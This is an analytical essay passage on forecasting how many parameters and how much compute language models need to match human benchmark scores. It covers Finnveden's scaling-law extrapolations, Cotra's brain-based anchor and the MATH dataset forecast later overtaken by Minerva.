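To attach sizes to these losses, Finnveden needed a scaling law that might hold beyond a trillion parameters, where the 2020 laws start to conflict. He chose the joint law of Kaplan and colleagues, which gives the loss of a model with N parameters after it has learned all it can from D tokens:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The constants are N_c = 6.4 × 10^13, D_c = 1.8 × 10^13, α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103. Finnveden assumed that models above a trillion parameters would read each token once, so that training takes 6ND operations. Many combinations of N and D reach any given loss, and the cheapest one satisfies

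D = (α_D/α_N) × D_c × (N/N_c)^(α_N/α_D)

Under this rule, tokens grow as N^0.74 and compute as N^1.74, so a model trained with ten times the compute would be about 3.8 times larger. For 175 billion parameters, the rule gives about 310 billion tokens, close to the number OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Finnveden gave two indications of how large the error in this step could be. A second set of constants from the same paper made his compute figures two to five times larger. The law also implies that GPT-3 could have reached its loss with only about a sixth of the compute OpenAI used. He attributed this to GPT-3 still being small enough to benefit from several passes over its data, and expected the gap to close in larger models.

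### The result in 2020

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, at a cost of around $1 billion. He thought five to six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion in 2020 prices. He was inclined to lower these estimates by about one order of magnitude after weighing better software against a possible shortage of text.

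He stated these conclusions in terms of compute. The parameter and token counts below are calculated from the rule above, not read from his graphs.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 3 × 10^26 | 9 trillion | 6 trillion |
| 32,000 times (average score of 90%) | 10^28 | 66 trillion | 25 trillion |
| 100,000 times | 3 × 10^28 | 130 trillion | 41 trillion |
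| 1,000,000 times | 3 × 10^29 | 480 trillion | 110 trillion |

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same sizes. If parameter count grows from GPT-3's 175 billion in proportion to the 1.74th root of training compute, a model trained with 10^28 FLOP would have 68 trillion parameters.

In 2020, ten trillion parameters was the optimistic end of Finnveden's estimate. His more likely range was 10 to 100 times higher, which he noted was close to the median in Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, where she estimates the number of parameters from the human brain.

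It would also have been hard to find enough text to train a model of 66 trillion parameters. Finnveden estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over a trillion tokens. Google Books might add four trillion words, and he thought training data could reach at least ten times the size of Common Crawl if there was enough commercial interest. The 25 trillion tokens in the table are somewhat more than that. Running the model would have been relatively affordable. OpenAI was charging one cent for 250 tokens, and if the price had risen in proportion to size, the model would have cost about two cents per word, compared with the 3 to 30 cents that freelance writers charged.

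Finnveden pointed out that none of the benchmarks tests the limits of human ability. He expected that a scaled-up model beating them all would fairly easily automate short tasks in customer service, telemarketing and research assistance, but would still be much worse than people at many important tasks. His estimate is therefore closer to a lower bound for matching experts than to a direct estimate, at least for models like GPT-3.

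A researcher in natural language processing raised a stronger version of this concern in the comments. On many tests, the human score is below 100% because the people who labelled the answers read ambiguous questions differently. A model can match that score by choosing any plausible answer, without detecting what makes a careful person prefer one reading. Beyond the human score, the test cannot be used to distinguish a mediocre model from an excellent one. The commenter added that SuperGLUE was already close to this point, since a model trained specifically on its tasks had roughly reached the human score.

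Finnveden agreed that a model would need to be much better to beat people on every question anyone could devise, but he did not think this was the right target. People and models have different strengths, so a model that beats people on every question will be far better than them on most. He gave the example of chess, where computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but he believed that people were still better in some positions. Anyone who waited for computers to win in every position would have dated their victory at least 20 years too late. His answer is convincing for a question about *most* language tasks, but the problem of ambiguous labels remains, because it affects ordinary questions as well as contrived ones.

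### Fitting each test separately

*Predictions for GPT-N* (2020) uses the same scores but reaches a less encouraging result. It covers 63 tests, counting variants, and looks at how scores on each one change with model size, without averaging them. The writer compared a few possible trends with a statistical method and judged the rest by eye, and warned that eight data points per test leave a lot of uncertainty.

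| Trend with size | Tests |
|---|---|
| Levelling off | Translation, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, OpenBookQA, RACE, CoQA, QuAC, ReCoRD and some others |
| Unclear, perhaps levelling off | SAT analogies, StoryCloze, Winograd, WinoGrande, SQuAD, DROP, COPA |
| Straight line | TriviaQA, WebQuestions, ARC, BoolQ, MultiRC, SuperGLUE as a whole and some others |
| Faster than a line | Arithmetic, anagrams, reversed words, removing stray symbols |
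| In steps | ANLI, RTE |

The writer concluded that about half of the skills would probably not improve much in larger models. If that were true, no number of parameters would take a GPT-3-style model to human level on most of these tests, unless it was already there.

There are good reasons to discount this conclusion. The post plots scores against size, which biases the trend towards flatness. Finnveden avoided this bias by using loss. Commenters also noted that accuracy has to level off eventually, and that GPT-3 was already fairly close to human performance or to 100% on LAMBADA, ReCoRD and CoQA.

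BLEU scores a translation by comparing it with a reference sentence, and larger models were gaining little on it. One commenter, who had been using GPT-3 to translate from Chinese and Indonesian (only 0.06% of its training text), argued that BLEU missed most of what GPT-3 could do, such as carrying tone across, filling in details that one language requires and another omits, and explaining cultural references. These are one enthusiastic user's impressions, but they show that scores can level off because of the measure's limits as well as the model's. Finnveden's guess of 55 as the maximum score also uses BLEU.

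A model's average score can rise smoothly while its scores on some tests stall and others jump, so a forecast of the average is a poor guide to any single test. Fitting each test separately shows these differences, which became quite clear with later models.

### How larger models fell against the curves

PaLM, which Google described in 2022, has 540 billion parameters and was the first model much larger than GPT-3 that could test the forecast. Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, added PaLM's scores to the old graph without refitting the sigmoids. Google had not reported a comparable loss, so he inferred one from the model's size and its 780 billion training tokens. That combination is close to what the 2020 laws recommend, since the rule above gives 720 billion tokens for a model of PaLM's size.

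PaLM's average score fell right on the curve drawn from GPT-3, but results varied by category. PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE and improved a great deal on ANLI. It was on trend for common sense and reading comprehension, and below trend for passage completion, pronouns and question answering. Finnveden gave the average little weight because the way it combines the categories is arbitrary. He also noted that two years of better training methods should have lifted PaLM above the curve, so he thought the result looked more like a shortfall.

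In 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, this time fitting the curves to both GPT-3 and PaLM. Neither developer had published its model's size. For PaLM-2 he relied on a leak reported by CNBC, which gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. He estimated that this was equivalent to between 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP of compute-optimal training. The low figure is the compute needed to train on 3.6 trillion tokens, and the high figure is the compute needed to train 340 billion parameters, both at 20 tokens per parameter. PaLM-2's average score was slightly above the curve at the low figure and slightly below it at the high one. Its scores in individual categories were above or below the trend in much the same way as PaLM's.

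For GPT-4, Finnveden used Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI had reported scores on only four of the more than 20 tests in his collection:

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-4 compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (challenge set) | School science questions | Above |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible continuation of an everyday scene | On the curve |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | Below |
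| DROP | Reading comprehension with some arithmetic | Below |

The average was again on trend. Finnveden had expected improved algorithms and further training after the main run to make GPT-4 better than its compute alone implied, so he called the result perhaps slightly under trend.

*Predictions for GPT-N* sorted the tests by the shape of their early trend, which was somewhat informative about whether they would score above or below Finnveden's sigmoid. ARC, in the straight-line group, scored above it, while WinoGrande and DROP, whose trends were unclear, scored below. The post was too pessimistic about HellaSwag, which had seemed to be levelling off. It predicted little gain from scale, but HellaSwag kept improving as Finnveden's curve predicted.

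The agreement between the averages and the curves is encouraging but doesn't establish much. GPT-4 used about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, so the check covers less than two orders of magnitude, and Finnveden's target of 95% is three orders of magnitude beyond that. Four nearly solved tests also leave little room for a large error, since neither the scores nor the curves can rise much further.

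### From 66 trillion to two trillion

When Hoffmann and colleagues published their scaling laws in 2022, it was clear that Finnveden's forecast had to change, but not by how much. In the comments on the PaLM post, one reader overlaid their graphs, extended the lines by hand and concluded that 10^25 FLOP would now achieve what had needed 10^27. Finnveden replied that this ignored the conflict between the 2020 laws, which his forecast already allowed for. He then tried the calculation himself but got stuck because the two groups' losses were not comparable. The new formula includes a minimum loss of 1.69 nats, which the old law lacks.

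For the 2023 update, he worked around this by taking each GPT-3 model's reported loss, finding the smallest numbers of parameters and tokens that would reach it under the 2020 laws, and putting those numbers into the 2022 formula. This gave each model a position on a new axis, which shows the loss above the floor. He didn't put each model's actual size and its 300 billion tokens straight into the formula because he thought this would make the small models look too good, as they had probably not been set up to make full use of so much text. The two methods differ by a factor of about four in equivalent compute for the smallest models and about 1.6 for GPT-3.

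With the same test scores, the average now reached 90% at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^28, a factor of 20 less. Finnveden estimated that 90% was about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three. Counting from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that puts 95% at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

The number of parameters these figures imply depends on how developers divide the compute between parameters and training tokens. The table uses the rule of 20 tokens per parameter and the division that needs the least compute under the 2022 loss formula. The last column gives that formula's prediction of each model's loss above the floor, including for the model designed by the 2020 rule.

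| Average score | Compute (FLOP) | How compute is divided | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10^28 | 2020 joint law | 66 trillion | 25 trillion | 0.081 |
| 90% | 5 × 10^26 | 20 tokens per parameter | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.090 |
| 90% | 5 × 10^26 | 2022 loss formula | 0.7 trillion | 120 trillion | 0.085 |
| 95% | 2 × 10^28 | 20 tokens per parameter | 13 trillion | 260 trillion | 0.052 |
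| 95% | 2 × 10^28 | 2022 loss formula | 3.6 trillion | 920 trillion | 0.048 |

The lower four rows run from 0.7 to 13 trillion parameters, which rounds to the familiar one to ten trillion.

The formula gives nearly the same loss for the three models in the 90% rows, though their sizes differ by a factor of almost a hundred. Finnveden's conversion partly guarantees this, since it ties the old losses to the new ones, but the similar losses still explain why the parameter count fell from 66 trillion. Under the 2020 rule, the model had less than half a token per parameter, so it had far more parameters than it could use with that much text. Trading most of them for more text keeps the loss about the same and cuts the cost by a factor of 20.

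Models of quite different sizes can perform about equally well with the same training compute. According to the formula, this is true of models with 0.7 trillion and 2 trillion parameters at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate of the compute needed for a given score is firmer than the estimate of the number of parameters.

### Whether the top of the curve can be known

Going from 90% to 95% multiplies the compute by 40 in the table above, or by about a hundred in Finnveden's rounded orders of magnitude, so the increase depends heavily on how the curve approaches its maximum. In a comment on the 2023 post, collected in *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*, Caballero objected that sigmoids do not extrapolate the performance of neural networks accurately. He recommended the function proposed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), which joins several power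 laws with smooth bends. Caballero and his colleagues reported that it can express the late, sharp improvements found in tasks such as arithmetic.

The logistic curve itself shows why the choice matters. As a function of compute C it can take the form

score = 1 / (1 + (C₀/C)^k)

where C₀ is the compute at which the score reaches 50%. Far below C₀ the score is approximately (C/C₀)^k, and far above it the remaining error is approximately (C₀/C)^k. The same exponent k governs both ends, so a model family that climbs slowly away from guessing must also approach the maximum slowly. A broken power law allows different exponents. After skimming the paper, Finnveden took this to be the heart of Caballero's objection: the speed at which models leave random performance may reveal nothing about how fast they converge on the maximum. He found that plausible.

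The exponent near the top of the curve could have a large effect on the estimate. If the average score follows a single logistic curve, reaching 90% with one order of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4 and 95% with three, the exponent k is about 0.16. If k were twice that near the top, going from 90% to 95% would take one order of magnitude instead of two, and a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about 4 trillion parameters to reach 95%. If k were half of 0.16, it would need about 130 trillion.

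Finnveden worried that the scores were too noisy to extend a line from the last few points. He suggested instead fitting a separate power law to all the scores above about 50%, or starting lower if there were too few of those. The estimate also depends on the choice of tests. One reader looked at the graph with GPT-4's four tests and estimated that a score of 95% was less than two orders of magnitude away, which would mean under 4 trillion parameters. Finnveden's figure of three orders of magnitude comes from the graph based on GPT-3 and PaLM, which he preferred because it covers more than 20 tests.

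### What the one-to-ten-trillion range assumes

The range depends on several assumptions besides the shape of the curve, and some of them could each shift it by a factor of ten.

- The tests represent most language tasks. They all date from 2020 or earlier, and by 2022 Finnveden expected harder collections such as MMLU and BIG-bench to be more informative than tests that models had almost solved.
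- A high average is enough. With eleven equally weighted categories, a model that is perfect in ten and no better than guessing in the other averages 91%.
- The guessed maximum scores are about right. If the best possible translation earns 45 on BLEU and not 55, a perfect translator gets only 0.82 on Finnveden's scale, and its curve will never reach 90%.
- Models with the same loss are equally good at the tests, whatever their mix of size and text. Finnveden called this the crucial assumption of his method in 2020, and was happy to make it because lower loss predicts better scores so well. The revision leans on it much harder, because it replaces a model of 66 trillion parameters with one of 2 trillion that has read more. If parameters help with some skills more than the loss reflects, 2 trillion is too few.
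- The 2022 formula holds far beyond the models behind it. The 90% target needs about 850 times Chinchilla's compute, and the 95% target about 34,000 times.
- Training text keeps its quality. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that developers were starting to mix in images and video, which may teach a model less per token than writing does and would raise the compute needed.
- Training methods stay about as efficient as they were. Finnveden did not expect this. In 2020 he wrote that he would not be surprised by methods ten or a hundred times more compute-efficient within five years. If a hundredfold saving came equally from parameters and tokens, the model needed for an average of 90% would shrink from 2 trillion parameters to 200 billion, about the size of GPT-3.

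## Estimates from the size of the brain

People can already do all the language tasks in question, so the size of the human brain offers another starting point for estimating how large a model must be. The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its median is about 300 trillion (3 × 10^14) parameters, which is roughly 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 and at least 30 times the usual guess of one to ten trillion.

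Cotra's estimate is for transformative AI (TAI), a more ambitious target than expert scores on language tests. In a summary of her report, Epoch AI describes a transformative model as one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies were running.

### From operations to parameters

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. This matches the conclusion of Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and unlikely (under 10%) that more than 10^21 is needed. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. Counting one operation per signal gives a crude estimate of between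 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 operations per second, a range that includes Cotra's figure.

She then multiplied by ten, because the artificial networks of 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain. A transformative model would therefore perform about 10^16 operations per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much material as a person does in one second.

The last step converts operations into parameters. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time it processes an input. Cotra estimated that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. She based this on the firing rate of synapses, on human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds, and on the speed at which people speak (2.5 words a second) and read (4 words a second). Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. At 10^16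 operations per second, a model would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra expected developers to prefer a high ratio of operations to parameters, since smaller models need less data, and settled on about 30, which gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

A dense language model has a lower ratio of operations per second to parameters. It performs two operations per parameter for each token. Reading four words a second means reading five or six tokens a second, so the ratio is about 11. The estimate would then be nearly 10^15 parameters. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the report, assumes a ratio of 10 and so gets 10^15.

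Finnveden cites an 80% range of 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 for Cotra's parameter count. The low end is less than twice the size of GPT-3. For simplicity, Cotra estimated the parameter count by shifting her distribution for operations per second down by a factor of 30. By her own figures, the uncertainty about that factor covers four orders of magnitude, but she did not widen the distribution to account for it.

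Finnveden estimates that the brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, which is very close to Cotra's median. The match is less striking because the estimate of the brain's computation is also based partly on the number and firing rate of synapses, and the conversion to parameters uses the firing rate again.

Cotra's report also includes a far smaller estimate, based on a hypothesis she calls the genome anchor. Under this hypothesis, a model needs as much computation as the brain but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is fewer than a billion. She gave it a weight of 10%, compared with 65% for the neural-network hypotheses behind the 300 trillion figure.

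### What a transformative model would have to do

Cotra pictured a transformative model trained in 2020 as one that would speed up economic growth tenfold, so that the world economy doubled by about 2024. It might do this by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering. She thought it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does in either case. Few language benchmarks require learning that efficient. She expected models trained only on short tasks to do a good deal of customer service, routine email and copy-editing.

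In her calculation, the difference between the two kinds of work appears as the effective horizon length: roughly, how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made a model better or worse. For text prediction this can be a single token. For learning an unfamiliar job it could be months or years. Training compute is then

C = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of operations per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds, and K × P^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs. The median runs from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty.

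Cotra's method uses the same parameter count P for every horizon, so it gives no smaller figure for tasks that take a person a few seconds. Anyone who wants a figure for language tasks has to use 300 trillion or reduce it by judgement. A transformative model would presumably match experts on most language tasks, so if the comparison with the brain holds, 300 trillion parameters should be enough, and quite possibly far more than needed.

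### Two routes that agreed until 2022

Finnveden could compare Cotra's estimate with his own because she assumed the same model size for every horizon. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, he reasoned that if her assumption is right, a model large enough to match people at predicting the next token is also large enough for longer tasks, and only needs different training. Test scores could then provide a second estimate of the size she had derived from the brain. Cotra's median falls inside his more likely range for near-optimal scores, 130 to 480 trillion parameters, which he took as some evidence that her estimate was roughly right.

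He thought his estimate could be too low or too high. The benchmarks cover only a small part of what people can do in a second or two, so solving them is easier than matching people on all such tasks. But scaling up GPT-3 and showing it a few examples is only one way to reach human level, and a group of researchers who cared about the problem might find a much better one within a few years. On balance, he thought his method was slightly more likely to overstate the number of parameters than to understate it.

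The agreement was fairly weak evidence even in 2020, because almost any estimate from the benchmarks would have fallen within an 80% range that covers more than six orders of magnitude.

The scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues, which recommend more training text per parameter, then made estimates based on test scores diverge from those based on the brain. A model size calculated from test scores falls if more text can substitute for some of the parameters. Estimates based on the brain fix the size at the outset, so following the new laws only increases the compute needed to train the model.

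In the comments on *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden measured the effect by rerunning his copy of Cotra's model with two changes. He raised the central value of the exponent α from 0.8 to 1, so that data grows in proportion to parameters. He also raised the data for a trillion-parameter model from a median of about 160 billion points to 21.2 trillion, the figure Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. The median training compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, the 5th percentile by about 2 and the 95th by about 3.5. Most of the increase comes from the second change, which multiplies the data by about 130. The higher exponent adds roughly another factor of three at 300 trillion parameters.

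The table compares the two routes on the assumption that the brain-sized model also trains on text alone, one token at a time. The earlier figures use the 2020 joint law, and the later ones use 20 tokens per parameter.

| | Benchmarks (average score of 90%) | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 2020 laws | 66 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Parameters, 2022 laws | 2 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Compute, 2020 laws (FLOP) | 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
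| Compute, 2022 laws (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^31 |

The gap in parameters grew from a factor of about 5 to 150, and the gap in compute grew from a factor of 14 to more than 20,000. The brain-sized model would also need 6 × 10^15 tokens, more than twice the upper end of Caballero and Neal's guess at how much good text people could collect this century.

The reader who had estimated the benchmark saving by overlaying graphs noticed that the two methods now differed by about four orders of magnitude in compute, and thought the conclusion depended heavily on which one to trust. The reader was inclined to trust the benchmarks less, because they seemed to put superhuman scores only about one order of magnitude away, which seemed implausible. Finnveden himself later estimated a saving of a factor of 20. Combined with the 2.5 orders of magnitude in the other direction, that gives almost the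 same gap.

The 2022 scaling laws make training more efficient, but they raise the brain-based estimate of the compute needed for human-level performance because that estimate fixes the model's size and lets its performance vary. The estimate could instead fix performance, by assuming that a 300-trillion-parameter model trained by the 2020 recipe on about 76 trillion tokens would have been good enough. The 2022 formula predicts the same loss for a model with about 9 trillion parameters trained on 180 trillion tokens, using a fourteenth of the compute. The new laws would then lower the brain-based estimate of size too, bringing it within the range of one to ten trillion parameters. Cotra's argument doesn't settle whether to fix size or performance, since she derived a size without saying what loss a model of that size should reach.

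### The case for the anchor

The best reason to take the brain seriously as evidence is that it can already do the tasks in question. The amount of computation it performs is also known, though only to within a few orders of magnitude. Every benchmark extrapolation, by contrast, starts from models that fail at these tasks and relies on a curve to predict when they will succeed.

GPT-3 gave the comparison with the brain some support. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is it a coincidence that GPT-3 requires roughly the same…* estimated that GPT-3 uses about 10^12 operations per token and that the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 operations of productive computation a second. At one token a second, the brain would use 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3. The commenter doubted that the two were this close by coincidence, since GPT-3 was notable because it was beginning to show human-like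 abilities. Similar abilities in a network a million times smaller than the brain would have been much harder to reconcile with estimates based on brain size.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses a similar method but presents the result as an upper bound. It takes a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations for one second of brain activity and assumes ten operations per parameter, which gives 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. This range assumes unlimited training data. Under the 2020 laws, a compute-optimal model must be about twice as large, so the final range is 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16. Using the factor of ten from the 2022 formula instead would give 10^13 to 10^17.

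The bound applies to anything a person can do in a second or less. The writer thought a second was probably long enough for one step of thought, and that a model could chain such steps to reason and plan. Expert work in language would then take many steps but wouldn't need a larger model. Most single tasks should need a model well below the bound, because they use only a fraction of the brain. Relatively small networks had already matched people at recognising images and choosing good moves in Go.

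### Objections and replies

A synapse is a living connection that changes over time, while a parameter is one stored number, so the two may not be equivalent. Cotra's method partly avoids this problem by counting operations instead of synapses. It still depends on a ratio of operations to parameters that happens to hold for common designs, and she named exceptions. These include the chess computer Deep Blue, which did a great deal of calculation with few learned parameters, and Google's GShard, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters on each token. A model that used a tenth of its parameters on each token would need 3,000 trillion in total to perform as many operations as a dense model with 300 trillion. For current mixture-of-experts models, it is therefore fairer to compare Cotra's figure with the number of active parameters than with the total.

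The brain could be much larger than its abilities require. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, far too few to specify 10^14 synapses one by one, so evolution cannot have tuned each of them separately. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* concludes that a model many orders of magnitude smaller might do as well. But it also argues that the brain may be unusually compact for what it does, because extra neurons add to an animal's weight and energy needs, while slow evolution does it no harm. The genome argument also applies only to what people inherit, and much of an expert's skill comes from learning, which can change synapses without any instruction from the genome.

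Another objection is that only part of the brain deals with language. If the share were a tenth, a language model would need 30 trillion parameters instead of 300 trillion. Finnveden wasn't sure this adjustment was fair. He argued that the relevant share is ultimately the part of the brain that handles planning, learning to learn and finding new scientific ideas, and he had no idea whether that is larger or smaller than the part that understands short pieces of language. His doubt seems justified for expert tasks. Summarising a legal judgment takes legal reasoning as well as grammar, so counting only the areas that specialise in language would give too low an estimate.

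People learn from much less data than neural networks do, which is harder to reconcile with the anchor. Cotra calculated that GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet in 2020 the model was still much less useful than a person in almost every language-based job. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, needed 400,000 years of play, while professional players train for a few years. A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses might therefore be much less capable than a person after any realistic amount of training.

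Cotra answered that evolution selected over many generations for brains that learn quickly, and that developers could do something similar through meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model with its own, faster way of learning new skills. That might require feedback over months or years of simulated experience. In her model, this enormously increases the compute needed for training but does not change the parameter count.

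For language tests, the amount of training text could also mean that a model needs fewer parameters than the brain comparison suggests. A model trained on text that would take a person 3,000 years to read can supply facts and examples that an expert would have to work out or look up. Under the 2022 formula, extra text can make up for a smaller size, within limits. It helps much less when a task needs a skill that the training text hardly covers, which is why the anchor suits Cotra's target better than it suits exam questions.

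### Later assessments

Cotra's original median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it up to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay that compares her report with later events. The writer found that most of her premises had held up well, including her expectation that progress would come from more compute, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

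The writer blamed the error mainly on the pace of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. She based this largely on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. According to Epoch's data, the gain was about 200% a year. Together with faster growth in computing power, this meant that effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a factor of 10.7 a year rather than 3.6. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence.

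These checks concern dates and compute, so they test the figure of 300 trillion parameters only indirectly. According to the essay, models could do most tasks that take people seconds by early 2026. Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model on short horizons was centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2020 methods. If effective compute grew 10.7 times a year from GPT-3's 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the largest training runs by early 2026 used the equivalent of 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. If these rough figures are right, models became competent at brief tasks with at most a hundredth of the effective compute Cotra estimated for a transformative model, so 300 trillion parameters is probably more than most short language tasks need.

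The faster progress also lowers the estimate for newer models, because Cotra's number is for models built with the methods of 2020. A threefold gain every year for six years is a gain of about 700 times. If that gain reduced the model's size and the amount of training text by the same factor, about 27 each, the equivalent of her 300-trillion-parameter model would have about 11 trillion parameters.

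## The forecast that competition mathematics would need 10^35 parameters

A few months after Cotra's figure of 300 trillion parameters, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) published a much larger one in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The paper introduced a test of competition mathematics on which language models scored between 3% and 7%. The researchers wrote that "assuming a log-linear scaling trend, models would need around 10^35 parameters" to reach 40%, which they called impractical. Fifteen months later, a model with 540 billion parameters scored 50.3%.

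### The test and the people who took it

MATH contains 12,500 problems, 5,000 of them for testing, from American high-school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME. One of the easier problems asks how many different pairs someone can pick from six marbles, when three are yellow and look alike and the others are red, green and blue. The answer is seven. The model has to produce the final answer instead of picking from a list, so guessing rarely works.

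For a human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six computer science students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. Three others got 13, 14 and 15. The best two got 18 each, or 90%, and one of them had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These scores are only a loose guide, because four of the six students co-wrote the paper and each question was worth five percentage points. The 40% accuracy in the forecast equals the lowest of these scores. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in theory, given enough time.

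### How a gain of 1.5 points became 10^35

They tested models from OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 families.

| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | Trained on exercises, then on MATH | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | Same | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | Same | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Same | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | Trained on MATH only | 5.6% |
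| GPT-3 | 13 billion | Eight solved examples in the prompt | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Eight solved examples in the prompt | 5.2% |

The largest GPT-3 did slightly worse than a GPT-2 model less than a thousandth of its size. The comparison is uneven because the GPT-2 models had first trained on AMPS, a collection of more than five million mathematics exercises that Hendrycks and colleagues assembled. OpenAI's service did not allow that much extra training for GPT-3. Only the four GPT-2 models had the same preparation, and the largest of them is just 15 times the size of the smallest.

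Hendrycks and colleagues do not show their calculation, but a line through the smallest and largest GPT-2 models reproduces the result. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters is 1.18 tenfold increases, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points, so each tenfold increase is worth about 1.275 points. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points:

log₁₀ N = log₁₀(1.5 × 10^9) + 33.1/1.275 ≈ 9.2 + 26.0 ≈ 35

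The slope divides the missing points, and the result is an exponent. A small change in the slope therefore changes the answer enormously.

| Points gained per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed | Parameters for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (half the measured slope) | 52 | 10^61 |
| 1.275 (measured) | 26 | 10^35 |
| 1.91 (half as much again) | 17 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2.55 (double) | 13 | 10^22 |

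The slope could easily be off by half, because the whole gain of 1.5 points amounts to about 75 of the 5,000 test questions, and a difference of fewer than 40 questions would be enough. A line through the two GPT-3 models that were only given solved examples gives about 10^29 parameters. If the target is the 90% that the best students scored, the GPT-2 line gives 10^74.

This forecast, too, depends on the choice of curve. A sigmoid from 0 to 100% drawn through the same two GPT-2 scores reaches 40% at about 10^19 parameters, sixteen orders of magnitude fewer than 10^35, because all the models were still on its flat lower part.

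*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits MATH scores with a formula much like the 2022 loss formula, but it predicts the negative logarithm of the pass rate instead of the loss. The pass rate is the share of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts. If the negative logarithm falls from 4.6 to 2.3, the pass rate rises from 1% to 10%, and halving it again raises the pass rate to 32%. Steady improvement on this measure would therefore look like very little progress at first on a plot of raw accuracy. The formula also accounts for the amount of training text and the number of attempts, which a line drawn against model size alone leaves out.

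### What Hendrycks and colleagues claimed

The forecast depended on the trend continuing. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that if it did, bigger versions of the same models would not solve MATH, and researchers would need new algorithms. They considered MATH an exception because they thought larger models were solving most other text-based tasks.

They also found evidence that other changes could substitute for more parameters. Training on AMPS brought the smallest GPT-2 model to about the level of a GPT-3 model that had 130 times as many parameters but had trained only on MATH.

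Writing out the solution before answering, which later became standard, did not help the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. It lowered the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 6.9% to 5.3%. The researchers suspected that early mistakes were causing errors in the rest of the solution, and suggested that written steps could raise accuracy once models became more reliable.

### Minerva

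They did not have to wait long. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, described Minerva, which Google built from three sizes of its general model PaLM. They made three changes:

- They trained PaLM further on mathematical text, using a collection of 38.5 billion tokens from scientific preprints and web pages, which they processed so that the formulas survived.
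- They put four worked problems in the prompt, so that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.
- They had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common final answer. This majority voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, while correct solutions agree.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
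| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

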